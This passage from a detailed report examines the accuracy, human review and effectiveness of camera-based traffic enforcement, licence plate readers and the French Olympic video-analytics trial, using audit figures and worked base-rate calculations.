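| Held phone | An object in the hand or on the lap | Whether the object is a phone and the car was in traffic |
| Unfastened belt | A strap across the shoulder and chest | Medical exemptions and, for a passenger, what the driver could have known |
| Rolling stop | The car's speed near the line | The position of the legal stop line and the definition of a stop |
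| Blocked bus or cycle lane | A vehicle in the lane and its plate | Lane map, hours, permits, and the reason for being there |
| Neglected property | Rubbish or high weeds | The boundary, the owner and the time allowed for clearing up |

### From 208 million checks to 114,000 fines

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives figures for each stage of the state's phone and seat belt programme, which ran on nine portable devices and 12 fixed lanes.

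| Stage | Cases in 2024 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Flags reviewed by the camera supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Possible offences reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |
| Fines later withdrawn | Included above, with no separate count | |

A check is not the same as a vehicle, since the software may assess one photograph for both a phone and a belt offence.

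Only about 4% of the software's flags ended in a fine. So few drivers break either rule that even a good detector produces mostly false flags. The programme also accepts many flags on purpose. According to the Queensland Audit Office, the large number of reviews lets people check more of the software's results while its accuracy improves. The software removes 98.7% of the work, and people make almost all the decisions about the rest.

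The supplier's staff see pictures that the system has automatically cropped to protect privacy. Two people at the revenue office then review each case the staff approve. In 2024 they rejected 23,000 cases, or 17% of those approved. Some of these probably had unclear pictures rather than plain errors, but the figure shows how much a first human check can let through. If the revenue office missed one bad case for every ten it caught, a rate invented here for illustration, about 2,300 drivers would have been wrongly fined that year, or 2% of all fines.

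The real error rate is unknown. The transport department checks every week whether the software's results agree with human assessments, but the audit report gives no error rate for the fines and no estimate of missed offences. In the Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), an MP asked the transport minister for the false positive and false negative rates and the share of fines that drivers contested successfully. The minister gave no figures and referred him to the Treasurer. QCCL's *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences* records that the department had told a civil liberties group it could not release commercially sensitive information belonging to the supplier. By contrast, every speed camera has a calibration certificate, and the cameras are typically accurate to within 1 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h, according to Brown and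 Raj.

Victoria, another Australian state, has more stages of review. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (VAGO, 2026), a report by the state's auditor-general, covers 31.4 million vehicles that the cameras photographed between July 2023 and September 2025. For every 1,000 vehicles, the software sent 147 images to human reviewers, who sent seven to the police, and the police issued six fines. Here too, about 4% of the images the software flagged led to a fine.

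An employee of the contractor, Jenoptik, looks at each flagged image first. A team leader confirms that the camera session was valid, for example that the camera stood in the right place. Two other employees then judge the image independently, and a team leader settles any disagreement. If the team leader is unsure, the police decide. Jenoptik gives the example of a wallet, which can look like a phone in a black and white picture.

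VAGO examined this process and concluded that it works as intended and reduces the risk of wrongful fines, but did not report how many wrongful fines were issued. It also found weaknesses in the department's oversight. The department did not verify some of the performance figures that Jenoptik reported about itself. After trials of a software update in 2024, the department's records were so poor that it could not be certain which version its cameras were running until it approved a new version in December 2025.

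### Where the known errors arose

The Athens pilot produced several kinds of errors, and leaked figures have made it look both better and worse than it was. According to Carscoops, the cameras generated about 13,000 cases in April and May 2026. Police officers had reviewed 5,500 of them and accepted 400, or 7%. The article gives a 3% approval rate because it divides the 400 by all 13,000 cases, including the 7,500 not yet reviewed.

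Even that figure combines a legal problem with software errors. Officers rejected 3,800 speeding cases because the cameras had calculated an average speed between two points, and Greek law does not yet provide for fines on that basis. The measured speeds may have been correct. Officers also rejected 1,300 of the other 1,700 cases they reviewed, or about three-quarters, mostly because of errors by the image software. It mistook dark objects for phones and misread drivers who were changing gear or using a vape. It also flagged missing seat belts when a dark shirt hid the strap or the front seat was empty.

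The leaked figures describe cases that officers threw out, although the headline says that the cameras fined empty seats and the article mentions automated notices. It is not clear how many drivers, if any, had to pay for an empty seat. The government reported 2,453 confirmed fines between late March and late May, six times the leaked number of accepted cases, so the two sets of figures almost certainly count different things.

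In other cases people approved the software's mistake. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* describes a Queensland driver fined A$1,161 for having a phone on his lap, although both pictures on the notice showed it in a windscreen holder. In Western Australia, a driver told the broadcaster ABC that the picture on her A$550 fine showed her belt correctly fastened, but strong sun made it look as white as her top. *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny* (McArthur, 2026) reports that she was still waiting for the result of her appeal.

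Errors in rules and records have affected far more people at a time. In Canberra, about 13,000 seat belt fines came into doubt in 2026 because the legal document that authorised the cameras mentioned phones but not seat belts, according to the Australian motoring site WhichCar, though the pictures may all have been accurate. Queensland mistakenly gave 1,842 drivers double demerit points, which count towards losing a licence, between November 2021 and August 2023. CarExpert's *Queensland double dips on demerits in seatbelt camera blunder* reports that 626 of them wrongly had their licences suspended.

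These administrative errors make up most of the recorded errors partly because they are easier to count. A wrong rule affects every case of a given type, so an authority can find the victims by searching a database. Someone has to look at the pictures again to count the misread ones.

There is no count of mistaken tickets from Virginia's stop-sign cameras. *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents* (Hawkins, 2026) describes one driver who received several tickets and wrote a statement to the camera company, Obvio, which removed three of them. Hawkins does not establish whether the software misjudged her speed, the settings were too strict or a reviewer was careless. The article appeared days before the state law on stop-sign and crosswalk cameras took effect, so her tickets probably came from an earlier programme. Obvio says police must approve each citation,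 but the article does not describe how they do so.

By September 2026 the cameras on Dallas's rubbish trucks had led to only about one citation for every 70 notices. This ratio is not an error rate, because an owner who clears the rubbish after a correct notice may never get a citation. The city would need to record why it closed each case to tell correct notices from mistaken ones.

### Why successful appeals do not measure error

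Western Australia began issuing fines from its new cameras in October 2025. By 17 April 2026, drivers had challenged 3,381 seat belt fines and the authorities had withdrawn 2,043, according to 4x4 Australia's *Heavy-handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals*. That is 60% of the challenged fines and about 4% of the 53,000 issued. WhichCar later reported that about 5,700 of more than 81,000 fines, or 7%, had been overturned. None of these percentages measures how often the cameras were wrong.

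Many withdrawn fines were based on accurate pictures. The state's police commissioner said that prosecutors drop cases when drivers offer a reasonable defence, because there is no real prospect of a conviction. It is often hard to prove that a driver knew about a passenger's belt. A Queensland court dismissed a fine on similar grounds in January 2026. As the camera showed, the passenger had moved the belt under his arm during the trip, but McArthur reports that the magistrate thought it unreasonable to expect a driver on a busy motorway to keep checking. Passengers accounted for 63% of Queensland's seat belt fines in 2022–23, according to Brown and Raj, so this defence could apply to many cases. In Athens the government accepted 52 of 420 objections, mostly because of medical emergencies, which a camera cannot detect.

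Many wrong fines may never reach an appeal. A driver who doesn't remember the journey can't easily contest the picture, and going to court takes time and money. In Canberra, about 6,500 drivers had already paid when the legal gap was discovered, and the authority regards their cases as settled.

An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that the fine was correct, either. Queensland law treats the image as evidence of what it shows. The civil liberties council argues that this leaves the driver to disprove the offence, while the transport department replies that the prosecution must still prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Brown and Raj say that reviewers who can't see the belt passing over the shoulder assume it is under the arm. If so, a poor picture can count against the driver, although the department says it issues no fine when glare prevents a clear view. Nearly 75% of the state's seat belt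 fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly, which is harder to judge from a picture than a missing belt.

The share of overturned fines also depends on the appeal rules and on how recent the fines are. Western Australia's transport minister said early in 2026 that drivers could appeal in "exceptional circumstances". A more generous policy raises the share even if the cameras don't change. Recent fines lower it because they are counted in the total before drivers have had time to contest them. Errors could be measured directly by drawing a random sample of fines and having people who do not know the original decision judge the pictures again. A second sample, from images that the software rejected, would show how many offences it misses. Brown and Raj found no public study of this kind for Queensland.

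### Do the cameras change how people drive?

The most favourable figures come from Western Australia, where WA Government's *Wear your seatbelt correctly* reports that the rate of detected seat belt offences fell by more than 80% between February 2025 and April 2026. Publicity and warning letters may explain part of the change, because WA Government's *Safety camera enforcement to start 8 October* describes a notable drop in offences before fines began, during seven months in which drivers received only cautions. The 80% figure also depends on where the cameras stood and how strictly reviewers judged the pictures.

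Victoria's results are weaker. The share of road users whom the cameras caught breaking the phone or belt rules fell by about a third, from 0.69% in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.47% two years later. Under the business case's forecast that offences would halve roughly every year, the rate would have fallen to about 0.17%. In public surveys in both 2022 and 2024, 52% of drivers and passengers admitted using a phone. The share of drivers who reported not wearing a belt properly rose slightly, from 2.2% to 3.0%. If people put the phone down only where they expect a camera, the rate caught by cameras would fall while the share admitting phone use stayed the same.

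An independent evaluation for the Victorian government found that the cameras catch offenders on a large scale but do less to change an individual's behaviour than a police officer's fine or a court appearance. Before the launch, researchers had suggested that a large programme might prevent up to 95 crashes a year. Annual road deaths in the state rose from 266 in 2022–23 to 295 in 2024–25, but VAGO warns that the increase may have other causes and does not prove the cameras ineffective. The next phase of the evaluation, due in May 2027, is to examine whether crashes and injuries fell. It will have no complete baseline, because the department did not collect figures on crashes linked to phones or seat belts before the cameras started.

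## Why do licence plate readers flag the wrong cars?

A driver who receives a wrong fine by post has time to contest it, but a wrong match on a police hot list can bring armed officers to the car within minutes, expecting to find a thief or a robber at the wheel.

Police mount plate readers on poles and in patrol cars. When a reading matches the hot list, an alert appears on an officer's or dispatcher's screen. The leading American supplier is Flock Safety, whose cameras scan roads in more than 6,000 communities, according to City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank.

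### Misread plates, bad records and lookalike cars

The software may confuse similar characters, or it may read every character correctly and still get the state wrong. American states number their plates independently, so two cars can carry the same combination, and a reader that gets the state wrong may flag the wrong car. IPVM, a company that tests security equipment, found in 2021 that Flock's readers named the wrong state in about one read in ten, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*. IPVM says Flock has since blocked it from buying cameras to test.

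A licence plate reader can read a plate correctly and still flag the wrong car because the police record is wrong. An officer may have mistyped the plate, or the owner may have recovered a stolen car without anyone updating the list. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes three lists that the department compares plates with. The state's list keeps a plate until the force that entered it removes it, and the LAPD unit that maintains the department's entries there can't remove those of other forces. Entries by the county sheriff never expire, while the LAPD's own manual entries lapse after three days.

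Officers can also match correct data to the wrong car. Flock's software lets them search by make, model and colour when they have no plate number, and many cars may fit the description.

### Few wanted cars among millions

Most misreadings do no harm because the wrong text matches nothing on the list of wanted cars. In *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport*, Britain's surveillance camera commissioner warned that even 97% accuracy meant up to 2.4 million misreadings a day, which implies about 80 million readings. Only a small fraction of the misreadings would raise an alert, but wanted cars are so rare that false matches can still outnumber real ones, as they did with Queensland's phone cameras.

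Bavaria shows the effect at full scale. The Bavarian government says that about 8.5 million vehicles a month pass its police readers, and that alerts lead to about 10,000 police follow-ups a year, usually a pursuit and a stop. The Humanistische Union's *Bundesverfassungsgerichtsurteil zur Kfz-Kennzeichenkontrolle*, a statement by a German civil liberties group, puts the share of false alerts at 98%. Assume that every correct alert led to one follow-up. Then

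correct alerts per month = 10,000 / 12 ≈ 830

all alerts per month = 830 / 0.02 = 41,500

false alerts per month = 41,500 − 830 ≈ 40,700

In Bavaria, the software raises a false alert for about one car in 210 and a correct one for about one car in 10,000. More than 99.5% of cars pass without an alert, but 49 of every 50 alerts are false. For half the alerts to be correct, Bavaria would have to cut false alerts by about 98%. The Humanistische Union reports that 92% of alerts in Baden-Württemberg and 93% in Hesse were false in 2017, and blames software that confuses I with 1 and O with zero.

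### The Roseville review

Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts in which Flock's software had matched a passing car to one on a list of stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to a felony. The department reports that 1,011 alerts (71%) were misreadings and the other 416 were correct. No misreading led to a stop or an arrest. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to press reports that Techdirt quotes, but the figures became widely known only in the summer of 2026.

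The department has not published the number of plates scanned or a breakdown of errors by type, so outsiders can't tell which errors were most common. In examples from its records, the software read 2s as 3s and Ns as Vs, and seemed to guess when a photograph showed only part of a plate. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) describes a driver whose plate the cameras misread at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8. The misread plate was on the list, so the same innocent car could trigger an alert on every trip. In at least two cases, the cameras also failed to capture any usable picture of a plate when suspects drove through the network.

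The 71% is the share of alerts that were wrong, but Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* treats it as the share of plates that the cameras misread. In an invented example, two in every 100,000 passing cars are on the list, the software misreads 5% of plates, and one misreading in 1,000 happens to match a listed plate. Among 100,000 cars, there would be about 1.9 correct alerts and 5 false ones, so about 72% of alerts would be false even though the software reads 95% of plates correctly.

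Flock blamed the way the Roseville cameras were set up. The city had asked for cameras that film only the backs of cars, to avoid recording faces, and Flock said they also used older hardware and stood higher and farther from the traffic than it recommends. The rear view alone is a weak explanation, since about twenty US states require no front plate and readers there also rely on the rear one. Height, distance and old hardware are more plausible causes, but the published records don't show how much each contributed. Flock also said the cameras had improved considerably, which the police disputed.

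The company's accuracy claims need careful reading as well. Flock says that in optimal conditions its cameras read more than 96% of *characters* correctly. A standard Californian plate has seven, and if errors struck each character independently, 96% per character would mean

0.96⁷ ≈ 75% of plates read without a mistake

If a camera reads each character correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it reads about 93% of seven-character plates correctly. Real errors cluster on dirty or blurred plates, so the true share would be higher. Jalopnik notes that Flock has claimed anything from 93% to 99% accuracy at various times. Both figures could describe the same camera if the lower one counts whole plates and the higher one counts characters.

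### Correct readings of outdated lists

Roseville sorted its alerts by whether the software had read the plate correctly, so the 416 "correct matches" may include cars that nobody was looking for any more. Two other places have counted such cases.

In Oak Park, a suburb of Chicago with eight Flock cameras, 15 of the 32 stops for stolen cars (47%) between August 2022 and April 2024 followed alerts that should not have been triggered, because the state's police database was out of date (Barnhart, 2024, *May 2024 Flock Analysis*). The cameras scanned more than 5 million plates in that period, and the police made 37 stops in all. Barnhart, who chaired the citizens' oversight committee, wanted the village to cancel its contract, but his counts come from the police's own reports to the committee. A memo from members who disagreed with him, published by the Village of Oak Park, partly explains the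 errors. It mentions 12 people whom officers released because of outdated records, and in two of those stops the owners had got their cars back without telling the force that had listed them.

The numbers are small and vary between periods. The Wednesday Journal (2024) reports 17 attempted stops from July 2023 to June 2024, a period that overlaps with Barnhart's. Eight drivers fled, and the nine completed stops led to eight arrests.

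The Los Angeles Police Department's Office of the Inspector General examined the alerts from readers in patrol cars in August and September 2025. There were about 50,000 alerts for 5,911 different plates, and many were duplicates from several patrol cars at one scene. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles without incident and made 74 arrests. They also confirmed 161 alerts as accurate readings, then found that the car was not stolen. That is roughly one such alert for every two recoveries, but the comparison is loose because the software lets an officer choose only one outcome per alert and enters "no action taken" if the officer chooses none.

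The inspector general's review doesn't establish how many of the 161 alerts led to a stop, although 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats them as 161 people whom the police had stopped. The LAPD replied that such cases generally happen because other forces or owners are slow to clear a plate from the list. It let its contract with Flock lapse soon after the review, but the 161 alerts came from readers made by another company, Axon, and a new supplier's readers would use the same lists.

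### Three wrong stops

The Institute for Justice, an American law firm suing two cities over their plate readers, analysed 27 wrong stops since 2018 from press reports and court records in *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). Machine errors accounted for about a third, and in the rest people had entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data. In nearly two-thirds of all the cases, officers pointed guns before they noticed the mistake. News stories favour dramatic cases, so these shares do not describe wrong stops in general.

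In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera read a 7 on a licence plate as a 2, and the misread number matched an entry on a watch list. Officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Anyone who compared the plate with the list entry could have seen the difference.

Licence plate readers can flag the wrong car when both the police report and the software leave out part of the plate. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a motoring journalist for days and then detained him and his wife in a shop's car park. He was test-driving a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM, on which the middle digits are small. The plate missing from a Los Angeles dealer was 34 03 DTM. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the journalist as finding that the police report gave only "34 DTM" and that Flock's software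 also ignored the small digits. The two omissions made the plates look identical, so checking the car's plate by eye against the report might not have revealed the mistake. If the report had included the full plate number, the software's reading of "34 DTM" would not have matched it exactly.

In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking but had no plate number to compare. A search by description turned up another red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away during the attempt. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one of them spent nearly a month in jail.

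### Recovered cars and prevented thefts

Los Angeles would have found some of its 337 cars without the readers, since owners find many stolen vehicles themselves and others turn up abandoned. To measure the readers' benefit, researchers have to compare places or patrols with and without them.

Two randomised trials tested plate readers on patrol cars more than a decade ago. One found no detectable effect on car theft. The other, in Arizona, found more recoveries and arrests but no fall in theft. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of crime programmes, rates plate readers "Ineffective" based on evidence of this kind. The trials provide little evidence about networks of fixed cameras, but they are still relevant to cities like Los Angeles, where most of the readers are in patrol cars.

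The best evidence for fixed cameras is a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, who summarise it in City Journal. They compared 216 police agencies, before and after their first camera went live, with about 1,800 agencies of similar size. In the year after activation, vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group, while other property crime did not fall as much. Flock Safety supplied the installation dates but did not fund the research, according to its *Independent Study* (2026).

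The share of thefts that ended in an arrest rose by about 16%, which would take the 2023 national rate from 8.2% to about 9.5%. But the increase began some months before the cameras were installed, and Mourtgos and Adams note that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. That push may also account for some of the fall in thefts. Flock adds that thefts fell most where they had been most common, but thefts in those places also tend to fall after a bad year. Stolen cars were not recovered sooner overall, though among those that were recovered, the typical recovery came about six hours earlier. The 11% estimate is therefore plausible but still needs confirmation. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion* similarly reports that vehicle thefts, property crime and shootings fell in a city that put readers on all its entrances and exits, though violent crime as a whole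 did not. The study follows trends within one city, so other changes there could explain the result.

There is less evidence on solved cases. Roseville lists the kinds of crime its readers have helped investigate, including attempted homicides and armed robberies, but gives no numbers. In Oak Park, Barnhart's committee received no report of an arrest or any other result from police searches of the database in 21 months.

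### Checks before a stop

Most of these errors would yield to a check that takes a few minutes, but no single check catches them all.

| Error | Check | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | Compare the photo, and then the car's plate, with the list entry | The plate is dirty or hidden |
| Wrong state | Read the state's name on the plate | A frame covers the name |
| Outdated entry | Call the force that listed the car | The owner never reported getting it back |
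| Mistyped or incomplete entry | Ask that force for the full plate and the car's details | The original report is wrong |
| Lookalike car | Look for evidence beyond the description | Officers treat the match as proof |

Roseville requires nearly all of this. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the list entry and calls the force that made the entry. An officer then finds the car, confirms the plate by eye and reads it back to the dispatcher. None of 1,011 misreadings led to a stop, which is the best evidence that looking at the plate works, although the department did the counting itself. In Bavaria, an officer compares each match with the picture on a screen and deletes the false ones, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018). By the estimate above, this removes about 40,000 false alerts a month. At 20 seconds each, the checks would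 take about 230 hours a month.

Checking the plate by eye does not show whether the list is out of date. In Los Angeles, the 161 cars that turned out not to be stolen had all passed the comparison because their plates were on the list. Under department policy, officers there should "attempt to verify" a record before a stop. Calling the other force, as Roseville does, should catch more of these cases, but Roseville has not published how many it caught.

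Automatic expiry would remove forgotten entries. Manual entries last 30 days in Roseville and three days in Los Angeles, but neither city has measured the effect. If the limit is too short, a car that is still missing drops off the list unless somebody renews the entry. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* lists the frequency of database updates among the factors that may explain why studies of plate readers disagree. To start measuring these effects, police forces could record, for every alert, whether the plate was misread, the entry was wrong or the car was really wanted. The inspector general has asked the LAPD to adopt a standard record of every stop that follows an alert.

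## Can software spot dangerous events in streets and stations?

Software for spotting danger has to recognise events that are less clearly defined than the characters on a number plate, such as an abandoned bag or a crowd starting to run. Organisations that run cameras want it because they have too few people to watch the footage. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains but only a few dozen video operators, who mostly turn to a camera after somebody has reported a problem.

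France tested such software around the 2024 Paris Olympics, in one of the best-documented public trials of its kind. The government set up a committee, the Comité d'évaluation, to evaluate the trial, which ran until March 2025. The committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers the period up to the end of December 2024.

### The French trial

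A law of May 2023 allowed the software only for protecting sports, leisure and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree then listed eight things the software could report: a person or vehicle in a forbidden zone, movement against the normal direction, an overcrowded space, a crowd surge, an abandoned object, a weapon, a fire, and a person on the ground after a fall. The law banned facial recognition and any link with other personal data. A person had to look at the pictures before an alert could lead to a decision about anyone.

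The four participants were the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. From April to December 2024 they used about 800 cameras in some 70 places, at about 30 events. The first three used software from the French company Wintics and Cannes used a product from Videtics, so the results mostly cover the Wintics software.

The interior ministry had ruled out software that keeps learning while in use, so any improvement during the trial came from site calibration. For each camera, staff chose which events to look for, drew the zones and set thresholds such as the number of people per square metre. A ministry representative had to be present throughout. Each alert gave the camera, the time and the type of event, but did not mark anything in the picture. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred operators to search the picture themselves so that the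 software would not influence their judgement.

### Intruders and dense crowds

The software did best with events defined by where people are, which way they are moving or how many there are. To detect an intruder, it only has to find a person and check whether the box around them lies in a forbidden zone, much as a traffic counter checks whether a car has crossed a line. RATP's figures for the Olympics show that the software did better with such events than with abandoned objects.

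| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |

The other users had similar results with intruders and crowds. SNCF counted 660 correct and 233 false intrusion alerts across all its deployments, a precision of 74%. At the Paralympics, the Paris police received 401 crowd-density alerts, 42 of them false, and 21 alerts for movement in the wrong direction, all correct. The police kept no such figures during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet used to the tool.

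Perspective caused many false intrusion alerts. Cameras film railway platforms at an angle, so in the image the head and chest of somebody standing safely on the platform may cover the track behind. If the forbidden zone includes that part of the track, the software reports an intruder. Staff reduced these errors by drawing the zones more tightly around places where a person would be in danger. At SNCF, the software also mistook passengers getting on and off trains for people on the track. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic water sports venue east of Paris, moving branches, animals and insects set off alerts.

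Density alerts had the opposite problem, because people in a tight crowd hide one another. The software struggled to separate them in footage from cameras mounted high up, and cameras too close to the crowd did not show whole bodies. Wrong-way detection was simpler but still depended on the settings. At a marathon in Cannes, the software had the permitted direction reversed, and the vendor did not correct it in time for the race.

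Even correct alerts seldom gave staff a reason to act. RATP's operators passed only 14 of 1,569 correct alerts to the security command post, and RATP counted only those as useful in the table. Some of the intruders in its tunnels were its own employees. The Comité d'évaluation calls such cases "operational" false positives, meaning that the software detects what staff set it to detect, but nobody needs the alert. Overcrowding, for example, tends to occur at exits and ticket machines, where staff are already present.

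RATP gives another reason, the exceptional number of security staff on the ground. About 30,000 police officers and gendarmes were on duty in the Paris region on an average day of the Olympics, according to *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a review of the trial for the French Senate's law committee. The alerts might have been more useful on an ordinary night, but the trial cannot show how much more, because the law confined it to events that attract heavy policing.

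SNCF's operators judged 357 of the 1,012 alerts they handled (35%) to be relevant, against less than 1% at RATP. But SNCF seems to have counted alerts that deserved a closer look, whereas RATP counted those that went to the command post. Only seven of SNCF's alerts led staff to intervene, six times for an intruder and once for an abandoned object. In one case, an operator found a person who had gone under a locomotive on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord in Paris. Police caught the person further on.

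The Paris police attribute one intervention to the software, at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a large uninhabited area across the river from the spectators. No officers were permanently stationed there, but cycle patrols could reach it quickly and a drone could check an alert first. The software is best suited to places like this, where there are too few staff to see everything but enough to respond. For the same reason, SNCF left out stations where nobody could have arrived in time.

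### Abandoned objects

Transport companies have the most to gain from finding abandoned luggage early. SNCF sets up a security cordon for about 14,000 objects a year, and the number of objects abandoned on RATP's network rose by 263% between 2019 and 2023. If an operator sees a bag within a minute or two, its owner may still be in the station, and the trains can keep running.

The software flags an object when nobody has been beside it for a set time, such as a minute. At the Olympics, SNCF received 270 of these alerts, and 168 were false. The software misidentified station furniture as luggage in 94 cases, and things like puddles, reflections or patches of light in 35. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment. That left 21 relevant alerts, about one in 13 of the total.

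Software that detects abandoned luggage has trouble with both the object and its owner. At the Gare du Nord, new furniture and rain puddles appeared after staff had calibrated the cameras, and the software treated them as luggage. It also mistook people sitting or standing still, including homeless people, for objects. The software can miss an owner who is just outside the picture, partly hidden behind the suitcase, or dressed in the same colour as the floor. Because it cannot tell people apart, it also misses an abandoned bag if a stranger is standing next to it. The method works best when the space around the object is empty, which is rare in a busy station.

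Some of these errors result directly from the privacy rules. Software that compared the colour of people's clothes could link a bag to the person who put it down, and the Comité d'évaluation asks whether a future law should allow this. The same function could also be used to follow anyone through a station.

In RATP's table, abandoned-object alerts were much less precise than intrusion alerts, yet about one in 100 was useful, compared with one in 140 for intrusions. The numbers are too small to rank the two, but they show that precision alone is a poor guide to how useful an alert is to a control room. One SNCF video operator, interviewed during a test in April 2024, was not bothered by the number of false alerts and said the reason for them was always clear. Opinions on the abandoned-object alerts were more mixed.

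### Fires, falls and weapons

The software did very badly at detecting fires and falls, which only the Paris police and Cannes tested it on. It mistook car lights, flashing beacons, illuminated signs and the reflection of a low sun on streets and fountains for flames. Dumitru and Spînu reduced such errors in their fire detector by requiring a detection to persist over several frames, but illuminated signs also stay visible over several frames. The Paris police recorded seven fire alerts at the Paralympics, three of which were false.

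Fall-detection software has to distinguish people who have collapsed from people who have chosen to sit or lie down, and the two may look the same in a single picture. The software often made more basic errors. In Paris it confused people with any object of similar size, so the police dropped the function before live use. In Cannes it mistook a pavement for a person on the ground. Wintics said that the limits of its fall detection were known when the ministry awarded the contract, and the ministry replied that a test was still worthwhile.

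Only Cannes tried to detect weapons, because Wintics considered its own software not good enough for this. During the film festival in May 2024, an outstretched arm or a person scratching their nose could set off an alert, while the software missed some guns that police officers carried close to the body. At the Christmas market, the city used lower cameras and better settings. The software then detected toy pistols and the rifles of soldiers on patrol, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons. Cannes sent officers to check only one alert in the whole trial, and they found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

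Even with better detection, a camera can find only a weapon that is in view, and by then the police may have only seconds to respond. The base-rate problem would also remain because weapons are so rare in most streets. In Cannes, the detections of soldiers and toys were correct, but officers did not need them.

Trials elsewhere have had similar problems. *Comparaison européenne et internationale sur les traitements algorithmiques en matière de vidéoprotection*, an annex to the French report by the interior ministry and the legal scholar Caroline Lequesne, describes a test at Willesden Green station on the London Underground from October 2022 to September 2023. The software was supposed to detect fare dodging, crowd surges and aggressive behaviour. Assaults were difficult to detect, and several times a passenger set off an alert just by raising an arm.

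Germany has gone further than France in one respect, because its street projects look for patterns of behaviour that the police associate with crime. Mannheim started such a project in 2018, and Hamburg tested one without facial recognition on the Hansaplatz square for three months from July 2023. The annex gives no error figures for either city, so these projects are little help in judging reliability. In Brussels, according to the annex, a human rights group says the police cannot respond to every alarm, but press reports mention gains in efficiency.

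The most favourable figures from Belgium are for a much easier task, finding illegal rubbish dumping in video. Software used for this in parts of Antwerp led to 87 fines in three weeks and did in 3.5 hours what would have taken an officer 70 hours, according to a press report quoted in the annex. Nobody had to rush to the scene, so a false alert wasted only the time needed to look at it.

In the United States, the best-known weapon detectors are walk-through scanners, which use sensors instead of cameras. The market leader, Evolv, promised weapon-free zones, but later tests found that its scanners failed to detect knives. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, obtained a court order against the company over deceptive claims. The case shows how far sales claims can differ from performance, though it provides little evidence about video software.

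### Missed events and silent alarms

The French figures give much information about false alerts but almost none about missed events. Calculating recall requires knowing how many events took place, including those the software did not report. That means watching hours of video or staging events, and the four users rarely did either.

SNCF planned to measure recall but ran out of time. It compared its incident reports with the alerts, but no reported incident fell within the places, times and event types that the software covered. After difficulties at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024, it examined the cameras it had set up to measure crowd density and concluded that none could have detected overcrowding from its position. The software therefore did not miss an event it could have detected, but a control room relying on it would have received no warning.

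At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software reported two police patrols entering the forbidden zone. The police checked for other intrusions only when the committee asked, and found none. Two out of two is encouraging but weak evidence, since software that missed half of all intruders would still catch both patrols one time in four. The committee had wanted staff to test the software by leaving bags and walking into forbidden zones. Staging such events is feasible. In London, the police showed weapons to the cameras at Willesden Green outside opening hours, although they did so to train the software, not to test it.

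Thresholds make the figures even harder to interpret. During the Cannes festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about two a minute around the clock, for one officer per shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Most functions did not work in dense crowds. Zone and direction alerts did work, but fewer than 40% of them were valid, and the people found in forbidden zones were the festival's own security guards.

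Cannes raised the thresholds for its later events. Officers who had called the first system discouraging told a committee member that the new one was manageable, but nobody knows what the software missed because of the higher thresholds.

Other users set very high alert thresholds from the start. RATP set the speed that counted as a crowd surge so high that it received no surge alerts during the Olympics. For density alerts, users often required more than ten people and over five per square metre, and Cannes received none during its festival. SNCF received two surge alerts in the whole trial, one of them correct. A lack of alerts may mean that there were no dangerous crowds, or that the threshold was too high to detect them.

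Careful calibration improved precision. In 23 days of preparation before the Games, 34% of SNCF's 662 alerts were correct, compared with about 58% of the 1,552 alerts in its live deployments. The Comité d'évaluation also reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts at the Olympics were correct, but by its other counts the share cannot have exceeded 78%. Only 107 of the density and abandoned-object alerts were correct, and SNCF had only 660 correct intrusion alerts across all its deployments.

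Calibration also went out of date quickly. Staff had set up many cameras in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch some off. When a knock or maintenance work moved a camera, its zones shifted and someone had to redraw them. Most events lasted only two or three days, which left little time to correct such errors. Operators could not mute a camera that kept sending false alerts.

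### The verdict and the new law

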